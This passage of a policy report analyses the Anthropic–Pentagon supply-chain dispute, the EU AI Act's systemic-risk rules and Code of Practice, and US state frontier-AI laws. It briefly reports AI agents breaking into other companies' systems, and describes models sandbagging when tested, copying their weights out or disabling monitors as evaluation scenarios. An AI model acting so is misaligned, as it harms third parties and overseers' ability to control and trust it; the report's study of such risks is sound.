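The argument about weapons is partly a technical claim, which the department can test in its own laboratories. The department also has a directive on autonomous weapons that requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but a secretary can rewrite it, so "lawful" offers less protection than it seems to. Surveillance is a harder case for the department. Agencies have bought commercial data about Americans, such as location histories, without warrants, and a model that combines millions of these records could reveal things no analyst would have had time to find. A contract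 that allows every lawful use will allow this kind of analysis until Congress, which is the right body to close the gap, changes the law.

A vendor's limits also give it less power to block government policy when the buyer has alternatives. Hegseth told Amodei that many other vendors had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break. If every leading developer insisted on the same limits, a handful of companies would in effect make military policy, and the department's objection would be much stronger.

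### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic had to challenge the designations separately because disputes under each statute go to a different court. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the government's actions on 26 March and on 27 August ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, refused in April to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of military technology during a war. It upheld that designation by two votes to one on 25 September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

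| | California court, August | D.C. Circuit, September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who might tamper with the system | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier be hostile? | Yes | No |
| Why officials acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Procedures the department skipped | A reason to overturn the decision | Harmless |
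| Outcome | Designation set aside | Designation stands |

The difference in wording explains much of the disagreement. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that the appeals court distinguished Lin's reading of the statute in her case rather than rejecting it. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the second statute also required malice, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

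The courts also drew different conclusions from similar evidence. By August the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and it had largely abandoned the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model in use. In Lin's view, that left only the department's distrust of a company that had criticised it. The D.C. Circuit gave the secretary more deference and found "ample support" for his decision, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that it was enough for the judges that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory influence later versions, and that they also cited the refusals at the CDC. On this reasoning, training a model to refuse certain tasks, which developers call alignment, can itself create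 a supply chain risk.

Lin's account of the motive fits the record better for the broadest measures. Anthropic's refusal of a contract term explains why the department stopped buying Claude, but not why a company that sells boots to the army should have to stop using Claude in its accounts department, or why Hegseth called Anthropic's stance "fundamentally incompatible with American principles". The D.C. Circuit considered a narrower measure, the exclusion of Claude from the department's own supply chain, and the refusal is a more plausible reason for that.

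Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, warning that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive panels in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November.

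### How buying differs from regulating

A president can change what the government buys by instructing the agencies. The executive generally needs a statute from Congress to regulate every chatbot in the country, and agencies usually have to publish draft rules and consider comments. Vought's memo came less than five months after the neutrality order, whereas the senators who negotiated a law on catastrophic risk in 2026 never published a text. But purchasing rules apply only to companies that want the government's business, the usual penalty is losing that business, and the next president can withdraw the rules as easily as they were issued.

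The government also has more constitutional freedom as a buyer than as a regulator. An agency may insist on a politically neutral chatbot for its own website, much as it may choose what to print in its leaflets, but a law requiring every chatbot to be neutral would be constitutionally very doubtful. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media feeds, the Supreme Court said that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance its own vision of ideological balance. Courts have not settled, however, whether a model's answers count as its developer's speech. Order 14319 itself says the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace".

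The government's freedom as a buyer also has limits. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government may define the programme it pays for but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside it. The neutrality principles are permissible under that rule as long as they concern only the model an agency buys. Other cases protect contractors from losing work because of their political speech, although courts weigh the contractor's rights against the government's interest in running its operations. Lin held that Trump and Hegseth could not rely on this more lenient test because they had used the state's sovereign power rather than its power over its own contracts. The department could have stopped buying Claude without any designation. The Yale administrative law blog Notice & Comment contrasts the rarely used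 statute the department chose with winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

### When contract terms reach other customers

Whether a federal requirement changes the product sold to everyone depends partly on which part of the product it affects. A vendor can give an agency its own system prompt or filter at little cost. Training is more expensive, so a small company that has to train a model differently for the government will probably sell that model to everybody. Anthropic was large enough to maintain Claude Gov alongside its commercial version. When Trump signed the neutrality order, he also directly encouraged "all American companies" to follow the government's example, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

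Requirements also spread through other contractors, which may drop Claude altogether to avoid maintaining two versions of a product, as with the proposed bans on Chinese models. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm after the February announcements, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with weapons. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026. Its agreement with the department was worth at most

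$200 million ÷ 2 years = $100 million a year

so most of the threatened loss would have come from other business.

Lin's ruling removed the ban on unrelated business and the order to other agencies. The surviving designation still lets the department exclude Claude from its own contracts, but Mondaq notes that contractors don't have to remove Anthropic's products until a contracting officer tells them to in writing. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says the government could use the same power against other American vendors whose restrictions conflict with what it considers operationally necessary. Developers that hope to sell to the military now have a reason to leave such restrictions out of their terms, though the incentive is weaker for a company with many other customers. Anthropic kept both of its restrictions and went public on 19 November at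 a valuation that CNBC put at almost $2 trillion.

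## The EU rules for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act is harder to avoid than American procurement rules, because a developer would have to keep its models out of the EU rather than just give up government contracts. The Act became law in 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. They require developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the dangers, but they do not define an aligned model. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these requirements and lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable.

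### From general-purpose models to systemic risk

The legal definition, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 51 Classification of general-purpose AI models*, covers models that display "significant generality", competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many other products. It excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

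Generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, uses a simpler criterion in its guidelines. A model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. This threshold is low. According to PPC Land, the guidelines give examples of models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters, some above the threshold and some below it.

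Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", broadly the risk that a highly capable model will cause serious harm across the EU, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights. A model falls in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model meets this test if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, still gives that threshold.

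The Act allows for the presumption being wrong in either direction. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue at the same time that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission is not persuaded, the heavier duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* lists the criteria, including the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. A developer can ask for a reassessment six months after designation.

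### The duties and the open-source exemption

Article 53 requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information about the model to companies that build products on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk to test the models (including by attacking them), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and intrusion.

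Developers who publish a model's weights under a free and open-source licence do not have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for other companies. They must still publish the training summary and have a copyright policy. A developer who charges for the model generally loses the exemption, and it never applies to a model with systemic risk. The legislators explained in recital 112 that they want early notice of such models because compliance may be harder to ensure after an open release.

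### Alignment in recital 110

The Act mentions alignment in recital 110, one of the explanatory paragraphs at its start. The recital lists risks that international discussions have identified, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". None of the articles on general-purpose models mentions alignment.

*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that recitals are not binding on their own, but that authorities and courts use them to interpret the articles. The Commission could use the recital to show that the duty to assess systemic risks under Article 55 covers the possibility that a model departs from human intent, although the recital does not specify whose intent matters. The Commission could then fine a developer for ignoring this possibility in its assessment, but not merely because its model departed from human intent.

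### How the Code of Practice works

In July 2025, the Commission published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, written by independent experts. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure for meeting the duty to assess and mitigate risks. Signatories that develop models with systemic risk must consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The chapter defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and lists misalignment among its causes.

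For loss of control, the procedure would go roughly as follows:

1. The developer writes scenarios, such as an AI agent copying its own weights to an outside server.
2. It sets criteria for deciding whether the risk is acceptable. These must include measurable tiers of capability, at least one of which the model has not reached.
3. It tests the model with state-of-the-art methods, including measures against a model that deliberately does badly because it detects a test. It then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, in numbers or in words such as "moderate".
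4. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must not go ahead. It can retrain the model, filter its answers, limit who may use it or keep it off the market, and then it repeats the assessment.
5. It sends the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, a report justifying the decision to proceed.

The report is due by the day of release. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. The developer can release the model without prior approval, which it would need under the licensing systems proposed in Washington. It must update the report when the model changes materially, and usually every six months if the model is among its most capable.

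Independent evaluators also get free access to a model after its release, unless it is no riskier than one already assessed. They can test the most capable version and read its reasoning where available. They can also examine the version with the fewest safeguards, because a filter can hide what the underlying model would do.

The deadline for a first report on a serious incident depends on the harm. A developer has two days after learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

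#### Who decides what is acceptable

Suppose two companies each test a model on 100 tasks in which it must disable a monitoring program without being noticed, and each model succeeds at 30. One company has set its highest acceptable score at 20 and the other at 50. The first must add safeguards or hold its model back, while the second can release its model. Both may be following the Code if each can justify its limit and has left a suitable safety margin.

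Companies must explain in writing why the limit they choose keeps the risk acceptable, and the AI Office sees the explanation without redactions. The Code also requires measurable tiers, which makes it stricter than letting each company follow whatever safety framework it already has. But the Code contains no number for officials to compare with the company's, so if they think a limit of 50, for example, is unreasonable, they have to argue the point with a developer that knows the model much better than they do.

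The tiers also measure alignment only indirectly. Developers must define them by what a model can do, and may add what it tends to do. This is a sensible precaution, because it is easier to show that a model can disable a monitor than to show that it never will. But it means a company can satisfy the rule on tiers without setting a limit on how often its model disobeys.

The Code comes closest to an alignment standard where it requires the report to specify which principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, and which topics it should refuse. The developer writes this specification too. The Code lists disregard for fundamental rights as an example of misalignment with human values, but it does not otherwise prescribe what the specification should contain. In the Madrid example, the Code would not settle how the assistant should choose between the landlord's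 wishes and full disclosure, though European privacy law would still apply.

### Waiting for technical standards

Under the Act, developers may rely on the Code until the publication of a harmonised standard, a technical document that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A developer that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply with the duties it covers. The Code offers less protection because, by its own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Developers who use neither must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

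In May 2023 the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk AI systems by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. High-risk systems are products for sensitive uses, such as software that screens job applicants. The missing standards were a main reason the EU postponed most of its rules on these systems to 2 December 2027, a date reported in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

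The 2023 request did not cover the systemic risks of general-purpose models. A standard for those risks would be harder to write, because experts do not agree on a test for loss of control. China had a national standard with pass marks a little over two years after its Interim Measures took effect, but that standard mostly tests single answers against a list of prohibited content. European standards writers would have to specify how to test an agent that works for days and may behave differently when observed. Until they can, developers will continue to make the choices that the Code leaves to them.

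### What training compute misses

The legislators set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations to capture models at least as capable as the most advanced ones at the time. The European Commission estimated in 2025 that a training run of that size cost tens of millions of euros. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* claimed in July 2025 that the threshold captured every existing frontier model.

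That was nearly true, but one exception had already alarmed American developers. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests, by DeepSeek's own account. It was built on DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual approximation gives

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

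or about a third of the threshold, and the further training that produced R1 probably added little. The largest Chinese training runs have since grown to about twice the threshold, on the estimates ChinaTalk used, so it now catches them.

The threshold also becomes too broad as computing gets cheaper. At the price assumed earlier for the Kill Switch Act, 10²⁵ operations cost about $17 million. More companies can afford that each year, while the best models move further ahead. The Commission can raise the threshold, and until then a developer well behind the frontier can try to rebut the presumption.

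#### Computation during use

A reasoning model can improve its answer by working on a question for longer. This adds nothing to its training compute, so a law that measures only training compute doesn't account for the improvement. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computation.

The Code partly corrects for this. Developers must account for the computing power that will be available when people use the model, and a material increase in capability from more computation is a reason to update the report. A developer that deliberately introduces such a change must finish the new assessment before offering the improved version. But the safety chapter applies only to models already in the systemic-risk class. A small model that becomes dangerous when someone runs it for a week might never enter that class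 unless the Commission designates it.

#### Distillation

Recital 111 counts the generation of synthetic data as part of training compute, so distillation does not escape the calculation completely. Imagine a teacher model that uses 400 billion parameters for each token and writes 1 trillion tokens of training text. A student with 70 billion parameters trains on that text and 9 trillion other tokens. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on one takes about six:

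2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10¹² = 8 × 10²³

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ = 4.2 × 10²⁴

The total is 5 × 10²⁴, half of the threshold. The compute used to train the teacher made its answers worth copying, but it probably does not count, because the teacher's developer did not train the teacher to improve the student. A developer that copied a competitor's hosted model would not know how many parameters the teacher has. The Commission could still designate the student, but only after finding and testing it.

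### Companies that modify another developer's model

Most companies that fine-tune a model do not take on a developer's duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company takes them on only if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The law firm Slaughter and May calls this an indicative criterion for a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and Technology's Legal Edge (2025) adds that the final judgment depends on the case. If the company cannot know or estimate the original model's training compute, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk.

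When a company modifies a model enough to meet the criterion, its duties cover only the modification. For example, it can add information about new training data to the existing documentation. The criterion does not apply to the original developer, whose later versions remain part of the same model's life cycle, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains.

This spares thousands of ordinary businesses from paperwork, but the criterion is a poor guide to danger. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so another company could spend nearly

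(3.6 × 10²⁵) ÷ 3 = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

on changing it without reaching the criterion. That is more than it takes for a new model to be presumed to have systemic risk. At the other extreme, stripping a downloaded model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that computing power. This is one of the most dangerous changes anyone can make to an open model, and it is also one of the furthest below the line. The Commission could argue that such a change is significant anyway, since the criterion is only indicative. The original developer should also have planned for it, because the Code requires safeguards that resist fine-tuning attacks and suit the way the model is released.

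### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these developers on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. It can demand documents, evaluate models, require corrective steps, and restrict access to the European market, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported. In extreme cases it can have a model withdrawn or recalled. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage takes over for companies with a turnover above

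€15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million

For a company with €30 billion in turnover, the maximum is €900 million.

In late July, before the Commission's powers began, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had attacked other companies' systems during tests. Officials said both companies had told the Commission before the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

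The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, gives the date as 24 August. A law firm's analysis, Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, gives it as 29 August. The analysis says one set of questions covered safety, security and outside evaluation, and another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In October the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and said several Chinese companies had also received binding requests (Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026)).

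In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. Uuk (2026) summarises the questions in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor. The Commission was still gathering information nearly four months after its powers began.

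It is also unclear whether the Act covers OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not released the model involved. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in development before they reach the market, which favours OpenAI. But Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development, and signatories of the Code promise to report serious incidents throughout a model's life cycle. The Commission has the better argument against a signatory whose unreleased model has broken into another company's systems, but the developer could use the definition's wording to contest a fine.

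Verification is a more general weakness. In an open letter described by Uuk, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves. They want the EU to check claims about computing power and test results, and to use its full range of sanctions. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is building its own secure test environments and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. If it can repeat a company's tests, it will have a much better basis for disputing the company's limits.

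### Whether Europe's market gives it leverage

The EU has about 450 million people, and few large companies want to give up that many customers. But AI companies have delayed products there or not released them there at all.

| Product | First release elsewhere | Availability in the EU | Legal concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Data protection |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025, with fewer features | Data protection |
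| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that process images | September 2024 | Licence excluded EU developers | "Unpredictable" regulation, in Meta's words |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | End of March 2025 | Competition rules for large platforms |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | End of February 2025 | OpenAI named no particular law |

These cases show that companies will make Europeans wait, but they provide little evidence about the effects of the AI Act's model rules, which did not yet apply to any of these launches. Most of the products arrived within about five months. Companies also made concessions during the delays, as when Google added privacy information and controls before launching Bard in Europe.

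In April 2025, Meta went further with Llama 4 and refused to license the models to people living in the EU or companies based there, though Europeans could still use products that others had built with them. Such a clause can also shift legal responsibility. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the European market, the duties for the model can fall to whichever company brings it into the EU as part of a product, even though that company may know little about how the model was trained.

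The best evidence of European leverage is the number of firms that signed the voluntary Code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. TechInformed reported that Meta refused to sign and called the Code too restrictive. No Chinese developer was on the first list.

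Signing the Code makes enforcement more predictable, because the European Commission promised to concentrate on whether signatories follow it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Bertuzzi also reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

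However, the signatures are weaker evidence of the EU's influence than they appear, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had their own safety frameworks and the Code let them continue to choose their limits. A rule that required them to withhold a profitable model would test that influence much better. xAI's partial signature suggests that it found the commitments on copyright and transparency harder to accept than the procedure for preventing loss of control.

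The size of the fines can strengthen or weaken the EU's position. A company with large European sales will pay a great deal to keep them. For example, etailment reports that Google changed its search results after the Commission fined it €890 million in July under the EU's competition rules for large platforms. But the maximum fine under the AI Act depends on worldwide turnover. If a developer earns €10 billion a year but only €200 million in Europe, one fine could reach €300 million, more than its annual European revenue. Such a company has good reason to leave the EU market if it thinks it might lose a dispute.

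The Commission has the least influence over developers who give their weights away and earn almost nothing in Europe. It can send them binding requests, order them to withdraw a model, and pressure European companies that host or sell the model, but copies that Europeans have already downloaded will keep working.

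## US state laws on disclosure and outside audits

Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that resemble the EU's Code. The largest developers must publish safety procedures and follow them, but they choose how much risk to accept. From 2028, Illinois will also require them to hire outside auditors, which addresses the complaint in Europe that too much depends on what developers report about themselves. None of the three states requires the models to be safe, although California's legislature came close in 2024.

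### From reasonable care to published procedures

SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take "reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed such a risk. Before training a model, they would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have required annual outside audits.

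Under SB 1047, a company that fully followed its own protocol could still have broken the law if the protocol was inadequate. Courts would have had to decide what care was reasonable, a difficulty shared by the duty that US senators discussed in 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it selected models by size and cost, when a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous, and that it did not account for whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

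Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The two bills differ mainly in what developers above the threshold must do. A California Assembly committee analysis calls SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and describes its approach as very light-touch. In his signing statement, Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

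*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) puts most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they identify dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, protect unreleased weights and manage models they use internally. With each new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

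Smaller developers above the compute threshold have lighter duties. They must publish a short report on each model's intended uses and restrictions. Like large developers, they must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. SB 53 also forbids developers to retaliate against employees in safety roles who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

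SB 53 makes a company's safety promises legally binding, because the state can fine a large developer for not following its own safety framework. But a company can weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that promises little also faces less legal risk than one that makes detailed commitments.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act went through a similar change. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to rewrite it. According to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), the agreed changes would replace a test based on computing costs with one based on revenue, lower the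 penalties and set up an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) drops the ban, and its duties closely follow California's.

Illinois's SB 315 kept California's basic design and added the outside audits that SB 1047 had included. The House passed it 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from self-reported compliance to independent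 verification.

The three laws define catastrophic risk in almost identical words, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information publicly available elsewhere and lawful activity of the federal government, so the states have stayed out of the dispute over military use.

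| | California SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10²⁶ operations, costing over $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Annual revenue, for the main duties | No test | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Harm | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |
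| Main duties | Reasonable care, shutdown capability, safety protocol, annual audit | Published framework and model reports, whistleblower protection | Published framework and model reports | Published framework and model reports, whistleblower protection, annual audit |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
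| Start | January 2025, audits from 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, framework and audits from January 2028 |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, since developers will offer their models in all three. That is true for the large American companies, but the largest Chinese training runs are well below the threshold, so the laws do not cover the open models that worry security officials most. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the definitions.

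New York and Illinois also forbid large developers to operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. The statement mainly covers the company's ownership, offices and contacts. Although the requirement resembles a licence, neither law lists an unsafe model as a reason to reject the statement.

The state fines are small for the companies they cover. A developer with $30 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 18 minutes. The maximum fine for that developer under the EU's rules would be about $900 million. Bad publicity and evidence for later lawsuits will probably worry a large developer more than the state fines.

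### Early evidence from California

SB 53 has applied since January 2026, but outsiders still know little about how well companies comply. The state does not have to publish its first summary of incidents until January 2027, which will contain only anonymised, aggregated information. The public records law does not cover the incident reports themselves. Outsiders can read the frameworks, including one Anthropic published in December 2025 for this law, and compare them with what companies disclose about each model.

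The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made such a comparison in February 2026. It accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that the company had classed as highly capable in computer security. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour for a model in that class, and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI denied any violation, saying its framework required those safeguards only when a model could also work autonomously over long periods, but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous.

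This dispute is some evidence that publication works, because an outside group with no special access could make a specific accusation. It also supports the concern about vague promises, because a prosecutor would first have to establish the meaning of a document that OpenAI itself wrote.

OpenAI may have had no duty to tell California that its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident generally requires death, injury or harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk, and nobody reported any deaths or a billion dollars of damage. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless the deception happens during an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI was testing hacking skills, so that exception might not apply, but the state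 would still have to prove both the deception and the higher risk. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their shorter deadlines would not have helped.

### Regulatory markets and California's new laws

Audits under the Illinois law check whether a company follows its own rules. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes a more ambitious system. The government would define the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators to achieve it. Companies would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete on cost and methods, while the government would monitor their results and withdraw the licence of any that performed badly.

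They argue that the government lacks expertise, while a private regulator can pay salaries closer to those of AI companies and change its tests as soon as the technology changes. Officials would only need to judge whether the regulator achieves the required outcome, which should be easier than designing the tests. Elected governments would still decide how much risk is acceptable, whereas the EU's Code and the state laws leave that decision to developers.

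CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes an early draft of the California bill under which the attorney general would have designated private bodies, for three years at a time, to certify AI models. If a certified model later injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. Legislators dropped both the certificates and the presumption.

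Newsom signed a much weaker version on 9 September 2026. According to the bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants must show that they can assess the risks of AI systems, and they propose their own tests and methods. Nobody has to hire one of these organizations, and *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary.

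SB 813 creates approved verifiers but leaves out the rest of Hadfield and Clark's system. The state does not define an acceptable level of risk, and companies do not have to buy verification. Some might still buy it to reassure customers or insurers, but a company that expects a bad result has little reason to.

At the same time, Newsom signed AB 1405, which regulates the auditors. From January 2029, auditors must join a public register before they sell or conduct audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They must disclose which standards they apply and keep their evidence for ten years. Anyone can report misconduct to the agency, which can remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to respond or correct the problem. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead of some of these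 requirements.

### An audit in 2028

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue promises in its framework to test every new model on 100 hacking tasks, and to add stronger safeguards if the model completes more than 40. In March 2028 it releases a model that completed 35. Under the text of SB 315, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audit might go as follows:

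1. The developer hires an auditing firm that has worked with experts in model safety. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
2. The auditors read the unredacted framework, the test records and the minutes of the meeting that approved the release. The developer may make them do this in its own offices and forbid them to take copies.
3. They discover that the company tested a version from January, then trained the model for six more weeks and released it without repeating the test.
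4. They report a material deviation from the framework, with the company's explanation, and recommend a new test after any further training. They also assess whether senior staff had the authority to delay the release.
5. The lead auditor signs the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and the attorney general.

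The attorney general could then sue the developer for up to $1 million for not following its framework. The auditors would have found a fault that outsiders could not have seen. But as under the EU's Code, the developer chose the limit, and the auditors do not have to consider whether 40 tasks is sensible. The audit also covers only the section of the law on frameworks and disclosure. The duty to report incidents to the state is in another section, so the auditors need not check whether the developer reported them.

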